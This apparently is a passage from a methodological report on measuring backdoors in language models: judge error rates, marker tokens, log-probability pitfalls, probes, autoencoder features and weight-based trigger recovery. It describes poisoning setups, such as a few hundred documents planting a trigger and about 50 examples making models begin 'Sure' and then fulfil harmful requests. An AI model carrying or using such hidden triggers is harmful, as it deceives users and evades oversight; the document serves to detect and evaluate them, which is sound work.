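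The shrinkage can be large. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators from published research to the same replies from two Llama models. The models were attacked with a string optimised to make them fulfil harmful requests. This is not a backdoor, but it raises the same question of scoring. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 replies by hand and counted 48 as successful attacks. The table shows the errors of four evaluators against these labels. The last column shows how large a true effect of 80 percentage points would appear given those error rates.

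| Evaluator | Successes missed, of 48 | Failures counted, of 992 | An 80-point effect would appear as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 3 | 20 | 73 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 66 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 45 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 18 |

The last column is only an illustration, because a judge's error rates depend on the replies it reads. Most of the successes that OpenAI Moderation missed were misinformation, which it has no category for, so it might do much better on a backdoor that produces threats. One person's labels are also an imperfect standard.

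A classifier's error rate can also differ between models. The older Llama appeared more vulnerable under the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%), while the newer one appeared more vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation (7.7% against 3.5%). The human labels showed little difference between the two models. OpenAI Moderation had flagged many of the newer model's refusals, mostly refusals of requests about bombs or weapons.

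A trigger could distort a judge's decisions in a similar way, because judges often see the prompt and a strange string in it might affect how they read the reply. The formula then no longer holds. Evaluators can reduce this risk by deleting the trigger and control strings from the prompts before the judge sees them, and by not telling the judge which condition each reply came from.

People also need to check the judge's decisions in every condition. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), annotators agreed with an automated judge on 577 of 600 decisions about one attack. The judge had missed 20 cases and wrongly counted three. But the annotators checked only replies from the poisoned condition. False positives would do the most harm in the clean replies, because those determine the base rate.

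Some judges give a score, so the evaluator has to choose a cut-off. Using one judge that scored outputs from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found an attack success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or higher as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5. They recommend reporting the judge's prompt and version, and the cut-off.

The measured rate also depends on which replies are in the denominator. Hughes and colleagues built backdoors that make a model speak negatively about a particular entity, and their judge excludes replies that don't discuss the entity, so unrelated negativity doesn't count. But suppose a trigger makes the model avoid the entity, so that only 10 of 100 replies discuss it and 8 of those are negative. The rate would be 80%, although only 8% of all replies would show the behaviour. Reporting the share of replies that discuss the entity would make this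 clear.

### Language switches and gibberish

Using a judge to measure compliance with harmful requests is little use during pretraining. A model that has not yet learned to refuse will continue harmful text anyway, so the base rate is high. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) therefore used switching from English to German and producing gibberish, which are both abnormal at every stage of training.

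They argue that a language switch is objective, easy to measure and largely independent of the model's capability. Switches can also be counted after near misses, which are triggers similar to the real one. Their trigger was three Latin words, and they measured how often the model stayed in English after a near miss. In one set of runs, poisoning reduced this rate somewhat, although the model still stayed in English when there was no trigger. The near-miss rate then recovered during further training on clean data.

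Language identification fails when a model stops producing language. In *Homeopathic Learning*, some students answered most triggered prompts with number lists or one endlessly repeated token. A German rate of 0% for such a student does not show that it failed to learn the trigger, because training may have broken its ability to answer at all. One of the paper's graphs marks these students separately, which is better than recording them as ordinary failures.

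Using languages as the target behaviour also makes it possible to train several distinguishable backdoors into one model. Students in the same study learned to answer Wilhelm in German, Pierre in French, Carlos in Spanish, Juma in Swahili and Dmitri in Russian, and never mixed them up. A student that had only learned to switch language after any foreign name could not have done this. However, these names suggest their languages, so unrelated names would be a stricter test.

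When the target behaviour was gibberish, Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the average perplexity of generated text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size they trained. An average doesn't show how often the backdoor works, since a rise of 500 in a tenth of the outputs and none in the rest would also average 50. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) instead measured the share of replies with perplexity above 100. This gives a rate, but it can't be compared with an average rise.

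### Single-token markers

Evaluators who plant their own backdoors can avoid most of these problems by making the target behaviour a single rare token.

1. **Choose the token.** A clean model should almost never produce it on the test prompts, with or without the trigger. If it does not appear in 1,000 independent replies, its true rate is probably below 0.3%.
2. **Check the tokenizers.** Each model's tokenizer should keep the marker whole in the exact place where it will appear. A preceding space or capital letter can change how a word is split.
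3. **Train it under one condition.** Triggered examples begin with the marker and continue with a normal answer. Clean examples and decoys have the same kind of answer without the marker.
4. **Count it under the others.** The evaluator counts replies that begin with the marker after the exact trigger, near misses, unrelated strings and nothing, and repeats the count on a reference model.

It is easy to choose the wrong output to count as the target behaviour. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) counted marker words to find out which of two personas a model had adopted. The user asked about a dead sourdough starter, and both "starter" and "dead" were on the marker list for one of the personas, a nurse, so any relevant answer would have looked like the nurse. The paper bases its conclusions on the other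 persona's markers, which did not appear in the question.

"Sure" would be another poor choice of target behaviour, because assistants often begin with it anyway. It can also change the rest of the response. In one experiment, about 50 poisoned examples made models begin with "Sure" nearly every time the trigger appeared, and the models then fulfilled harmful requests.

The marker needs a fixed position because it is more likely to appear by chance in a long reply. If a word makes up one in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 1% of 100-token replies will contain it, but almost 10% of 1,000-token replies will. Counting the marker only when it is the first token of the reply removes this effect.

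A single token also avoids the penalty that long sentences incur under exact matching. If a model has a 95% chance of producing each correct next token, it will produce a 20-token sentence correctly only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. At 99% per token, it will do so 82% of the time. A small difference in how well two models learned the sentence can therefore look like a large difference in how well they learned the trigger. The same problem occurs in a milder form when one tokenizer splits the marker into three tokens.

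An evaluator who did not plant the backdoor can't choose the marker, but can look for words that accompany the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues gave the same 100 triggered prompts to a backdoored model and its control, then compared how often each token appeared in the answers. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, they selected "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". "Blue" would be a poor marker on its own because it has many other uses. For the backdoor that removes refusals, they looked for words that became less frequent.

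### Bees, crows and harmful advice

The target behaviour doesn't have to resemble anything dangerous to be counted exactly, but this is also the method's main limitation. *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows both the advantages and the limits of using arbitrary behaviours. It fine-tuned models on stories about human characters and tested whether the AI assistant adopted the characters' habits. In one dataset, when someone tells the characters not to do something, helpful characters start talking about bees and dismissive ones start talking about crows. If the assistant starts talking about bees after the same trigger, it almost certainly learned this from the stories about helpful characters, which is why the paper calls these behaviours tracers.

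Models might simply learn to talk about bees more easily than crows, so the researchers also trained models with the animals swapped. Suppose the tracer's rate is the sum of the character's influence (h for helpful, d for dismissive) and the ease of learning the animal (b for bees, c for crows). The two experiments then give differences of

(h + b) − (d + c) and (h + c) − (d + b)

and their average is h − d, so the animals cancel out. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' tracer in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. The researchers found the same pattern when the trigger was rudeness and the tracers were talking like a pirate and using Shakespearean English. They also used otters and octopuses to compare characters from elite and less prestigious universities, with rates of 49.6% and 21.7%.

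Detecting these tracers still required a judge, because the assistant could express them in many ways. Searching for the word "bees" would avoid the need for a judge, but it could also match unrelated mentions, since one test conversation was about planning a backyard barbecue, where bees might come up naturally.

*Story Imprinting* also used a harmful behaviour. In 100 of 6,000 stories, a helpful character gives subtly harmful advice after an insult. GPT-4.1 trained on these stories gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and never with a polite one. A stricter cut-off on the judge's scores reduced the rate with rude users to 9.1%.

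The harmful behaviour was harder to interpret than bees or crows. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, gave harmful advice to rude users 2.6% of the time before any fine-tuning and 5.0% after training on harmless stories alone. In some of these conversations it had withdrawn good advice, apparently because it took the insult as a rejection of that advice. The researchers therefore ran a second test with fixed messages, in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In this test, the GPT-4.1 models trained on 100 harmful stories almost never gave unsafe recommendations, while those trained on 2,000 did so 8.4% to 64.4% of the time, depending on the scenario. Some of the 16% may therefore come from eagerness to please, although the second test may also have been too unlike the stories to activate a weakly learned trigger.

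An arbitrary marker avoids this ambiguity, but it may spread to other prompts more or less readily than harmful advice does. *Story Imprinting* notes that if characters always began with "YEAH", the assistant might copy the word through superficial pattern-matching. Harmful advice is worded differently in every situation, so a model has to learn something more abstract, and its existing safety training may also make it less likely to give such advice. In O'Brien and colleagues' models, for example, counting German or Shakespearean replies would have overestimated how far the risky advice leaked.

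Evaluators can check whether a marker is a reasonable substitute for a harmful behaviour by training a second set of models with the same trigger, prompts and decoys, but with the harmful behaviour in place of the marker. If both sets respond to the same near misses, the substitution is reasonable. If they don't, the selectivity measured with the marker applies only to the marker.

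## When do log-probability scores give a false picture of selectivity?

An evaluator can measure how likely a model is to give a particular reply without waiting for the model to write it. The evaluator adds the reply to the prompt, runs the model once over the whole text, and reads off the probability the model gave to each token of the reply. The sum of the logarithms is the log-probability score:

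log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the reply. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) gives this formula for multiple-choice tests, where the highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. With natural logarithms, scores are in nats. A score of 0 means certainty, −2.3 means a probability of 10%, and −4.6 means 1%.

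In a backdoor evaluation, the fixed reply is the target behaviour, such as a refusal sentence. Log-probability selectivity is the log-probability of that reply after the trigger minus its mean log-probability after the control strings.

### Cheap scores for rare behaviour

Log-probability scoring needs only one run per prompt, and nobody has to generate or judge replies. It can also detect behaviour too rare to appear in sampled replies. Sumit and colleagues generated 960 answers per condition. If a model never refuses in 960 independent answers, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers). Their answers came in groups of eight to the same instruction, so the real limit is somewhat higher.

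An event with probability μ occurs about once in 1/μ ordinary runs, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, so an evaluator would need about a million replies to see a one-in-a-million refusal once. Such rates can matter because large-scale use can turn unlikely outputs into eventual certainties, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes. A log-probability score doesn't depend on observing a refusal, so it can register a probability of 0.00000001 as easily as one of 0.5.

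### Large differences between tiny probabilities

Suppose a model gives a refusal sentence a probability of 0.00000001 after control strings and 0.0001 after the trigger. The log-probability score rises by 9.2 nats, but users would see the sentence only once in 10,000 triggered prompts. Suppose a second model gives it a probability of 0.50 after control strings and 0.99 after the trigger. The score rises by only 0.68 nats, although the trigger adds 49 refusals per 100 prompts.

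The first model is more than 13 times as selective as the second when measured by log-probability. This is because a difference in logarithms measures a ratio, and the first trigger multiplies the probability by 10,000 while the second roughly doubles it. If a model already produces the sentence half the time on control strings, no trigger can raise the log-probability by more than 0.69 nats.

The 9.2 nats may still be evidence that training linked the trigger to the sentence, but the link is far too weak to make a working backdoor.

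Averaging the scores over prompts can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose one model gives the sentence a probability of 0.99 on half the triggered prompts and 0.00000001 on the rest. It will refuse about half the time, but its mean score is −9.2. A second model that gives the sentence a probability of 0.01 on every prompt has a mean score of −4.6. The second model looks much more likely to refuse because the mean of the logarithms depends heavily on the prompts where the behaviour almost never occurs.

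### Long replies

The refusal sentence that Sumit and colleagues used, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that.", has 12 tokens in Qwen and Llama. Evaluators often divide the log-probability of such a sentence by its number of tokens, which can make the tendency to refuse look stronger than it is. An average of −0.27 per token corresponds to a typical token probability of 76%, but the total over 12 tokens is −3.24, so the model would write the whole sentence only about 4% of the time. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to model answers, reports this kind of per-token figure as a "length-normalized probability".

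The average is high partly because the later tokens are easy to predict. During scoring, the model receives the correct beginning of the reply even where it would have written something else. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) describes this procedure, known as teacher forcing. A model that would never begin with "I'm sorry" can still predict "help with that" when given "I'm sorry, but I can't".

Suppose the first token of a twelve-token sentence has a probability of 0.0001 and each of the others has 0.95. The average log-probability per token is −0.81, but the model writes the sentence only about 6 times in 100,000. If a trigger raises the first token's probability to 0.1, the sentence becomes a thousand times as likely, yet the average rises by only 0.58.

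Training can also raise the average log-probability without making the model more likely to begin the sentence. If training on polite English raises the probability of each of the eleven later tokens from 0.80 to 0.95, the average rises by 0.16. Scoring the first few tokens separately would reveal both problems.

### Text length and tokenization

Adding token log-probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens favors short texts, because every extra token lowers the total. Comparing a one-token marker with a 12-token refusal this way is therefore unfair. But dividing by the number of tokens makes the result depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.

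*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found that, in a grammar test, when a singular verb had two tokens and its plural had one, the singular had the higher average log-probability per token after the early stages of training, even where the plural was correct. The second token of a split word is usually easy to predict from the first, which raises the average. A one-token word with a probability of 1% scores −4.6. A two-token word whose tokens have probabilities of 1% and 99% is about as likely, but its average is −2.3.

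The number of tokens doesn't affect whether a sentence's average log-probability in one model is higher after the trigger or after a control, but it does affect comparisons between models. The refusal sentence is 14 tokens long in Gemma and 12 in Qwen and Llama, so the same 4% probability gives an average log-probability per token of −0.23 in Gemma and −0.27 in the other two.

Dividing by the number of characters avoids this dependence on the tokenizer, but *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that neither kind of average was always better for ranking answers. Another correction subtracts the text's score without the prompt, which removes the advantage of generally common texts.

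*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) shows that such corrections can achieve little. It used school science questions to compare two models trained on the same knowledge, one only in English and the other only in Spanish. Ranking the answers by raw log-probability put the English model 5.3 percentage points ahead, and subtracting each answer's score without the question only reduced the gap to 4.4 points. When the models had to write their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%, so the scoring method had created nearly all of the difference.

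### Competing outputs

Liu and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by a single § symbol and scored their models by comparing the probabilities of two labels, "Positive" and "Negative". They counted the attack as successful on a positive review if "Negative" had the higher probability. This rule ignores everything else the model might write. If "Negative" has a probability of 0.0002 and "Positive" 0.0001, the attack counts as a success, although the model would almost always write something else.

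The prompts contained two worked examples, which probably made the models likely to answer with one of the labels. This is less certain after a near miss such as "§ §", where a model might continue the pattern with a third §. Adding the two labels' probabilities in each condition would show how likely the models were to answer with a label at all. The scoring rule also treats 51% against 49% the same as 99% against 1%, so a model can have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% even if it writes the wrong label only about half the time.

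Scoring a single rare marker avoids the problems of length, but its probability still depends on the competing tokens. A language model first gives each token k a number z_k, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. For a marker m,

log P(m) = z_m − log Σ exp(z_k)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the marker's logit is 2 after both a control string and the trigger, and the logarithm of the sum is 12 after the control and 9 after the trigger because the trigger makes the model less sure how to begin. The marker's score rises from −10 to −7, although its own logit has not changed.

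An evaluator can check for this by also scoring a few rare tokens that never appeared as markers in training. If m′ is one of them, then

log P(m) − log P(m′) = z_m − z_m′

and the competing tokens cancel out. If the trigger raises the scores of the unused tokens as much as the marker's, it has only made the model less certain.

A change in a model's usual output can even reverse a comparison. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) disturbed either the early or the late layers of three language models and measured how well the models then predicted mathematical solutions and encyclopedia articles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the early layers seemed to matter more for mathematics (a difference of differences of 0.025), but the sign flipped (−0.025) when tokens containing only spaces or line breaks were excluded. Disturbing the late layers had made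 the three models predict a single space at 70% to 91% of positions in the mathematical texts, where a space was often the correct token. A trigger that makes a model favour one common token could distort the average score of a long refusal in the same way.

### Scores and refusals in distilled models

Mansurov and colleagues trained student models on the teacher's text or its probabilities, using either general instructions or number lists. No student ever wrote the fixed refusal sentence word for word, so the team also scored that sentence to look for a weaker tendency to write it.

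The sentence has 22 tokens in Qwen and 23 in Gemma. The table multiplies the published averages for Gemma-4B by 23 to get the implied probability of the whole sentence. The refusal rates come from the language-model judge. Both measures are averages over four triggers.

| Gemma-4B model | Score per token | Implied probability of the sentence | Replies judged refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation, with trigger | −3.20 | 10⁻³² | 4.0% |
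| Taught by text, number lists, with trigger | −2.71 | 10⁻²⁷ | 3.1% |
| Taught by probabilities, number lists, with trigger | −2.49 | 10⁻²⁵ | 15.9% |
| Taught by text, general instructions, with trigger | −1.38 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.1% |
| Taught by probabilities, general instructions, with trigger | −0.58 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 54.3% |
| Teacher, without trigger | −0.49 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.3% |

The log-probability scores did not rank several models correctly by how often they refused. The student taught by text on general instructions was about 100 billion times as likely to write the sentence as the student taught by probabilities on number lists, but it refused only about a seventh as often. The same reversal occurred in Gemma-2B, though not in the two Qwen students. One likely reason is that training on instructions makes ordinary English sentences more probable, while training on number lists does not.

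The last row is even more misleading. Without a trigger, the teacher scored better than any triggered student in the table, yet it refused only 2.3% of the time. The teacher had learned the exact wording of the refusal, so it gave most of the sentence a high probability once the scoring procedure had supplied the beginning. The best student refused in its own words, and the probability of one sentence doesn't count refusals worded differently.

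Log-probability scores can also differ widely between models that almost never refuse. Before distillation, Qwen3-1.7B scored −4.95 per token and Qwen3-0.6B scored −2.36, a gap of about 57 nats over the whole sentence, yet both refused fewer than 1% of triggered prompts.

The low scores are consistent with the absence of exact matches, as Mansurov and colleagues argue, but they would also be consistent with many exact matches. The researchers generated replies by always taking the most likely next token. On its best prompts, the strongest Gemma-4B student averaged −0.41 per token, which corresponds to a probability of 66%. If every token had that probability, each would be the most likely choice and the student would write the sentence every time. The absence of exact matches means that at least one token, perhaps an early one, was less likely than an alternative.

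The table gives the students' scores only on triggered prompts, so it can't show whether the trigger raised them.

### Why the scale changes the result

Comparing the selectivity of two models means comparing two differences, and the result can depend on the scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a 100-kilometre drive. Increasing speed from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

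Their paper follows up a warning by the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) considers a memory experiment in which the probability of recall falls further over time in one condition than in another. If recall is not proportional to the quality of the stored information, the difference between the conditions may persist, vanish or reverse when measured by quality. The larger fall in recall therefore does not by itself show that people forget faster in the first condition.

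The next table compares three scales for the two invented models and for a real teacher and student. The real pair comes from the Llama models that Sumit and colleagues trained with "tq" in random positions. The figures use their generated refusal rates. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of refusing.

| Model | Trigger | Controls | Difference in probability | Difference in log-probability | Difference in log-odds |
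|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, almost never refuses | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Invented, often refuses | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 4.6 |
| Llama teacher | 0.999 | 0.706 | 0.293 | 0.35 | 6.0 |
| Llama student | 0.459 | 0.299 | 0.160 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

The four models rank in a different order on each scale. Distillation made the Llama model less selective in probability and log-odds but more selective in log-probability. This is the only one of the 18 pairs in which the difference and ratio versions of selectivity changed in opposite directions.

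Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike, but near either end a single answer can change them greatly. The Llama teacher refused in all but one of its 960 triggered answers, and one more refusal would have made its log-odds infinite. The three Llama teachers trained with "tq" at the end refused every time, so on this scale they are all infinitely selective, even the one that also refused after 91% of the control strings.

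Some comparisons hold on every scale that preserves the order of the rates. Loftus shows that this is true when the order of the conditions reverses, which he calls a crossover. The Gemma teachers with randomly placed triggers refused more often than their students after "tq" but less often after the control strings, so no such scale can make the students look more selective. In the Llama pair, the teacher refused more often than the student in both conditions, so which model looks more selective depends on the scale.

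For a single model and a single control string, selectivity also has the same sign in probability and log-probability, but the signs can differ when selectivity is averaged over several controls. Suppose a model refuses 40% of the time after the trigger, 99% after one control and 0.1% after another. Selectivity is about −0.10 in probability but +2.5 in log-probability, because the very low rate after the second control outweighs the high rate after the first in the average log-probability.

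Whether to compare probabilities or log-probabilities depends on the question. Estimating how many harmless prompts a deployed model will refuse requires differences in probability. Log-probabilities may be better for finding the first signs of a learned trigger, because a model can learn a great deal before its refusal rate visibly changes.

### The case for log-probabilities

Log-probabilities do have advantages besides low cost. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling Llama 3.1 8B to adopt different personas changed its multiple-choice results. The average standard deviation of the scores was 0.013 when they ranked the answers by log-probability and 0.020 when the model wrote its answers. Less variation is useful if the extra variation in written answers is noise, but a method can also be stable because it misses real changes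 in what the model writes.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that a single output can misrepresent a model. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities will sometimes produce a false answer even though the model strongly favours the true one. Similarly, a single refusal after a control string is weak evidence that the string sets off the backdoor. Repeated sampling solves this problem for common behaviours, but rare ones require many more samples.

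Log-probabilities are most useful for a single-token marker at the start of the reply. The evaluator can convert each score back into a probability and average the results over N prompts:

expected rate = (1/N) · Σ exp( log P(m | xᵢ) )

This gives the expected rate at which the marker appears in replies to those prompts. It avoids the bias from averaging logarithms, but it applies only if the model samples from its unmodified probabilities. Many deployed systems favour likely tokens or exclude unlikely ones when sampling, so a marker with a probability of 0.0001 may never appear.

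Evaluators should therefore also generate replies and compare how often the behaviour occurs with the rate calculated from the scores. If the two rates agree where the behaviour is common enough to count, the scores are more credible where it is rare. They could still be inaccurate there, since the software might process the two kinds of test differently.

For rare behaviours that can take many forms, better sampling may be a good alternative to scoring one sentence. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically shift their sampling towards partial replies that seem more likely to lead to the rare event. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead uses the prompts most likely to elicit a behaviour to forecast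 how it will appear at a larger scale.

Evaluators can compare models' selectivity on several scales. The genetics paper *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* calls an interaction scale-independent only if it is statistically significant on every scale considered. The broadening in the Gemma students would count as scale-independent under this rule, but the change in the Llama pair would not. A result that fails the rule may still be useful, but the evaluator should name the scale and explain why it suits the question.

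The trigger and the controls also need to be scored identically, including any trailing space. Many tokens include the space before a word, so a prompt that ends with a space can stop partway through a token. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found that prompts ending partway through a token made the correct continuation at least 100 times less likely, a loss of 4.6 nats or more. If an evaluator left a space after the control strings but not after the trigger, the target text could score 4.6 nats higher after the trigger even in a model with no backdoor.

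## Can the model's internals show that a trigger was learned?

The tests so far compare what a model writes after different prompts. Researchers can also examine the model's activations (the numbers each layer passes on while it processes a prompt) or the weights that fine-tuning changed. This could show how a trigger leads to the behaviour. One component might detect the trigger and another might carry a signal to later layers, while a third might be active only because the model has already started to refuse or to write in German.

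A difference in activations after the trigger proves little by itself. Qwen models receive "tq" and "zx" as different tokens, so the early layers of both clean and poisoned models represent the two strings differently. Even the Qwen teachers that refused after almost any two letters had enough information to tell these strings apart, but their refusals didn't depend on it.

### Control tasks for probes

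A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe may succeed because the probe itself has learned the task, so its success doesn't establish that the model represents the property, though researchers often conclude that it does.

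To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 tags of the real task and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Each word kept its label wherever it occurred. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise the labels. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

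A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second could memorise almost any labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. In a task about grammatical links between words, a probe with a hidden layer scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

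A control task replaces a probe's labels, much as control strings replace a trigger, to show how high the score would be without the thing under test. The choice of control matters here too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the control is unnaturally easy to memorise.

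*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) instead uses controls that target one rival explanation. Its probes predict whether an internal state copied from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

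A probe for "tq" should be trained to distinguish prompts ending in "tq" from prompts ending in control strings. If the comparison prompts are left unchanged instead, the probe may learn to detect any odd ending. The evaluator should also train the same probe on a clean model, where it will probably work too because "tq" is part of the text.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that a model's activations really encode the property. But the model may not use what they encode.

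### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested detection and control separately in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless backdoors. Ending an English prompt with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue in French, and ending it with "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue in German. These triggers work up to 99% of the time.

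Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, another open model family, whose training data contained 50 conversations, repeated twice, with a trigger for German replies. In early tests, the released Apertus models did not respond reliably to the trigger. The researchers suspect that there were too few examples. It took a behavioural test to show that Apertus had no working backdoor for a study of its internals to explain.

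For Gaperon, they trained sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that split a model's activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation as

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction that belongs to feature j, and hⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the h values are zero, and a feature fires when its value is above zero.

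To find features related to a trigger, the researchers compared three kinds of text: 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger, 10,000 ordinary translation requests, and roughly 100 million tokens of pretraining text without the trigger. The translation requests help to exclude features that respond to the target language in general. The researchers ranked features by their F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

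Recall is the share of triggers on which a feature fires, and precision is the share of its firings that occur on triggers. For example, one feature fired on 99.4% of the French triggers, but only 21.3% of its firings were on triggers, so its F1 was 0.35.

The researchers then intervened on up to ten of the best-ranked features, using 100 prompts. They set the features to zero on triggered prompts to test whether the backdoor depended on them. They also added a feature's direction to the activations on prompts without the trigger, to test whether that feature could produce the behaviour by itself.

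The table gives the best results for the 8-billion-parameter model at layer 15, using autoencoders trained with extra examples of the trigger. The residual stream is the running total that each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks read from and add to.

| Target language | Location of the features | Best F1 | Target language after activating a feature | Fall in target language after removing features |
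|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Feed-forward | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | Feed-forward | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three locations contained nearly perfect detectors, but only changes to the residual stream had much effect on the backdoor. In the strongest French case, removing the selected features cut the French rate from 82% to 3%. The model was not just producing gibberish after the removal, since 89% of the continuations were in English.

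The evidence that a feature can produce French is weaker because it comes from only one of four residual-stream autoencoders at this layer. The other three never produced French on more than 4% of untriggered prompts. Antoun and colleagues think German was harder to induce because it made up less than 1% of the training data.

The autoencoder can also break the backdoor. In two of the four French cases, replacing the activations with the rebuilt version reduced the French rate to 0% before the researchers had removed any feature. They counted a removal only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the rebuilt activations, because otherwise a poor autoencoder would have looked like a successful intervention.

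### Why a selective feature can have several roles

Antoun and colleagues argue that a high F1 can't show what a feature does, because features with different roles can all be active at the end of a triggered prompt and inactive on most other text. One might recognise the phrase, another pass the signal on, and a third register the chosen language. Researchers had already traced such a sequence in Gaperon for the French trigger. Early attention heads combine the words of the trigger, the signal travels through the middle layers in a form that ordinary probes for language don't detect, and the last feed-forward block turns it into French words.

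The best-ranked French feature at layer 31, the last layer, appears to register the choice of French, which was already fixed by that point. It fired on 95% of triggers, but its precision was only 19%, and the tokens it promoted were mostly common French words. A method that estimates each feature's contribution to the output marked it as important, but removing it together with two others did not reduce the French rate, which rose from 71% to 77%.

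The detectors may also be less specific than their scores suggest. The French and German triggers have the same top-ranked feature, number 11807, in one of the residual-stream autoencoders at layer 15, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. This feature can't determine which language the model uses, since it responds to both triggers. It might respond only to those two phrases, or to any grand-sounding phrase in mock Latin. About ten false alarms in some 100 million tokens rule out many broader patterns, but ordinary pretraining text probably contains few mock-Latin phrases. Testing the feature on made-up phrases like "Lunaris Aeternum Gloria" would be much stricter.

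Inducing a behaviour by activating a feature is weak evidence of a learned trigger unless the same intervention fails in a clean model. Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text that never contained the triggers and still found features that, when activated, switched the output on untriggered prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time. Any model that can write French probably has features for doing so, and activating one could produce French with or without a backdoor.

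### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect, then estimates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary:

σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here ΔW is the difference in one weight matrix, and x(k) is the typical input to that matrix when the model reads token k, measured on the trusted original model. If the model learned "ledger" as a trigger, the weight change should affect "ledger" more than other words.

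The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning the same model changes how it reacts to some tokens whatever the training data contains. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes have a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with the scores from pairs of clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for that token among the clean pairs. In a direct comparison on three backdoored models, the method found the trigger in all three with this correction and in none without it. The clean pairs supply a base rate for weights.

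Khilar finalized the method and then tested it on triggers invented afterwards. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. This is impressive, since a vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. But the method recovers only one token of the trigger phrase, so for "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger".

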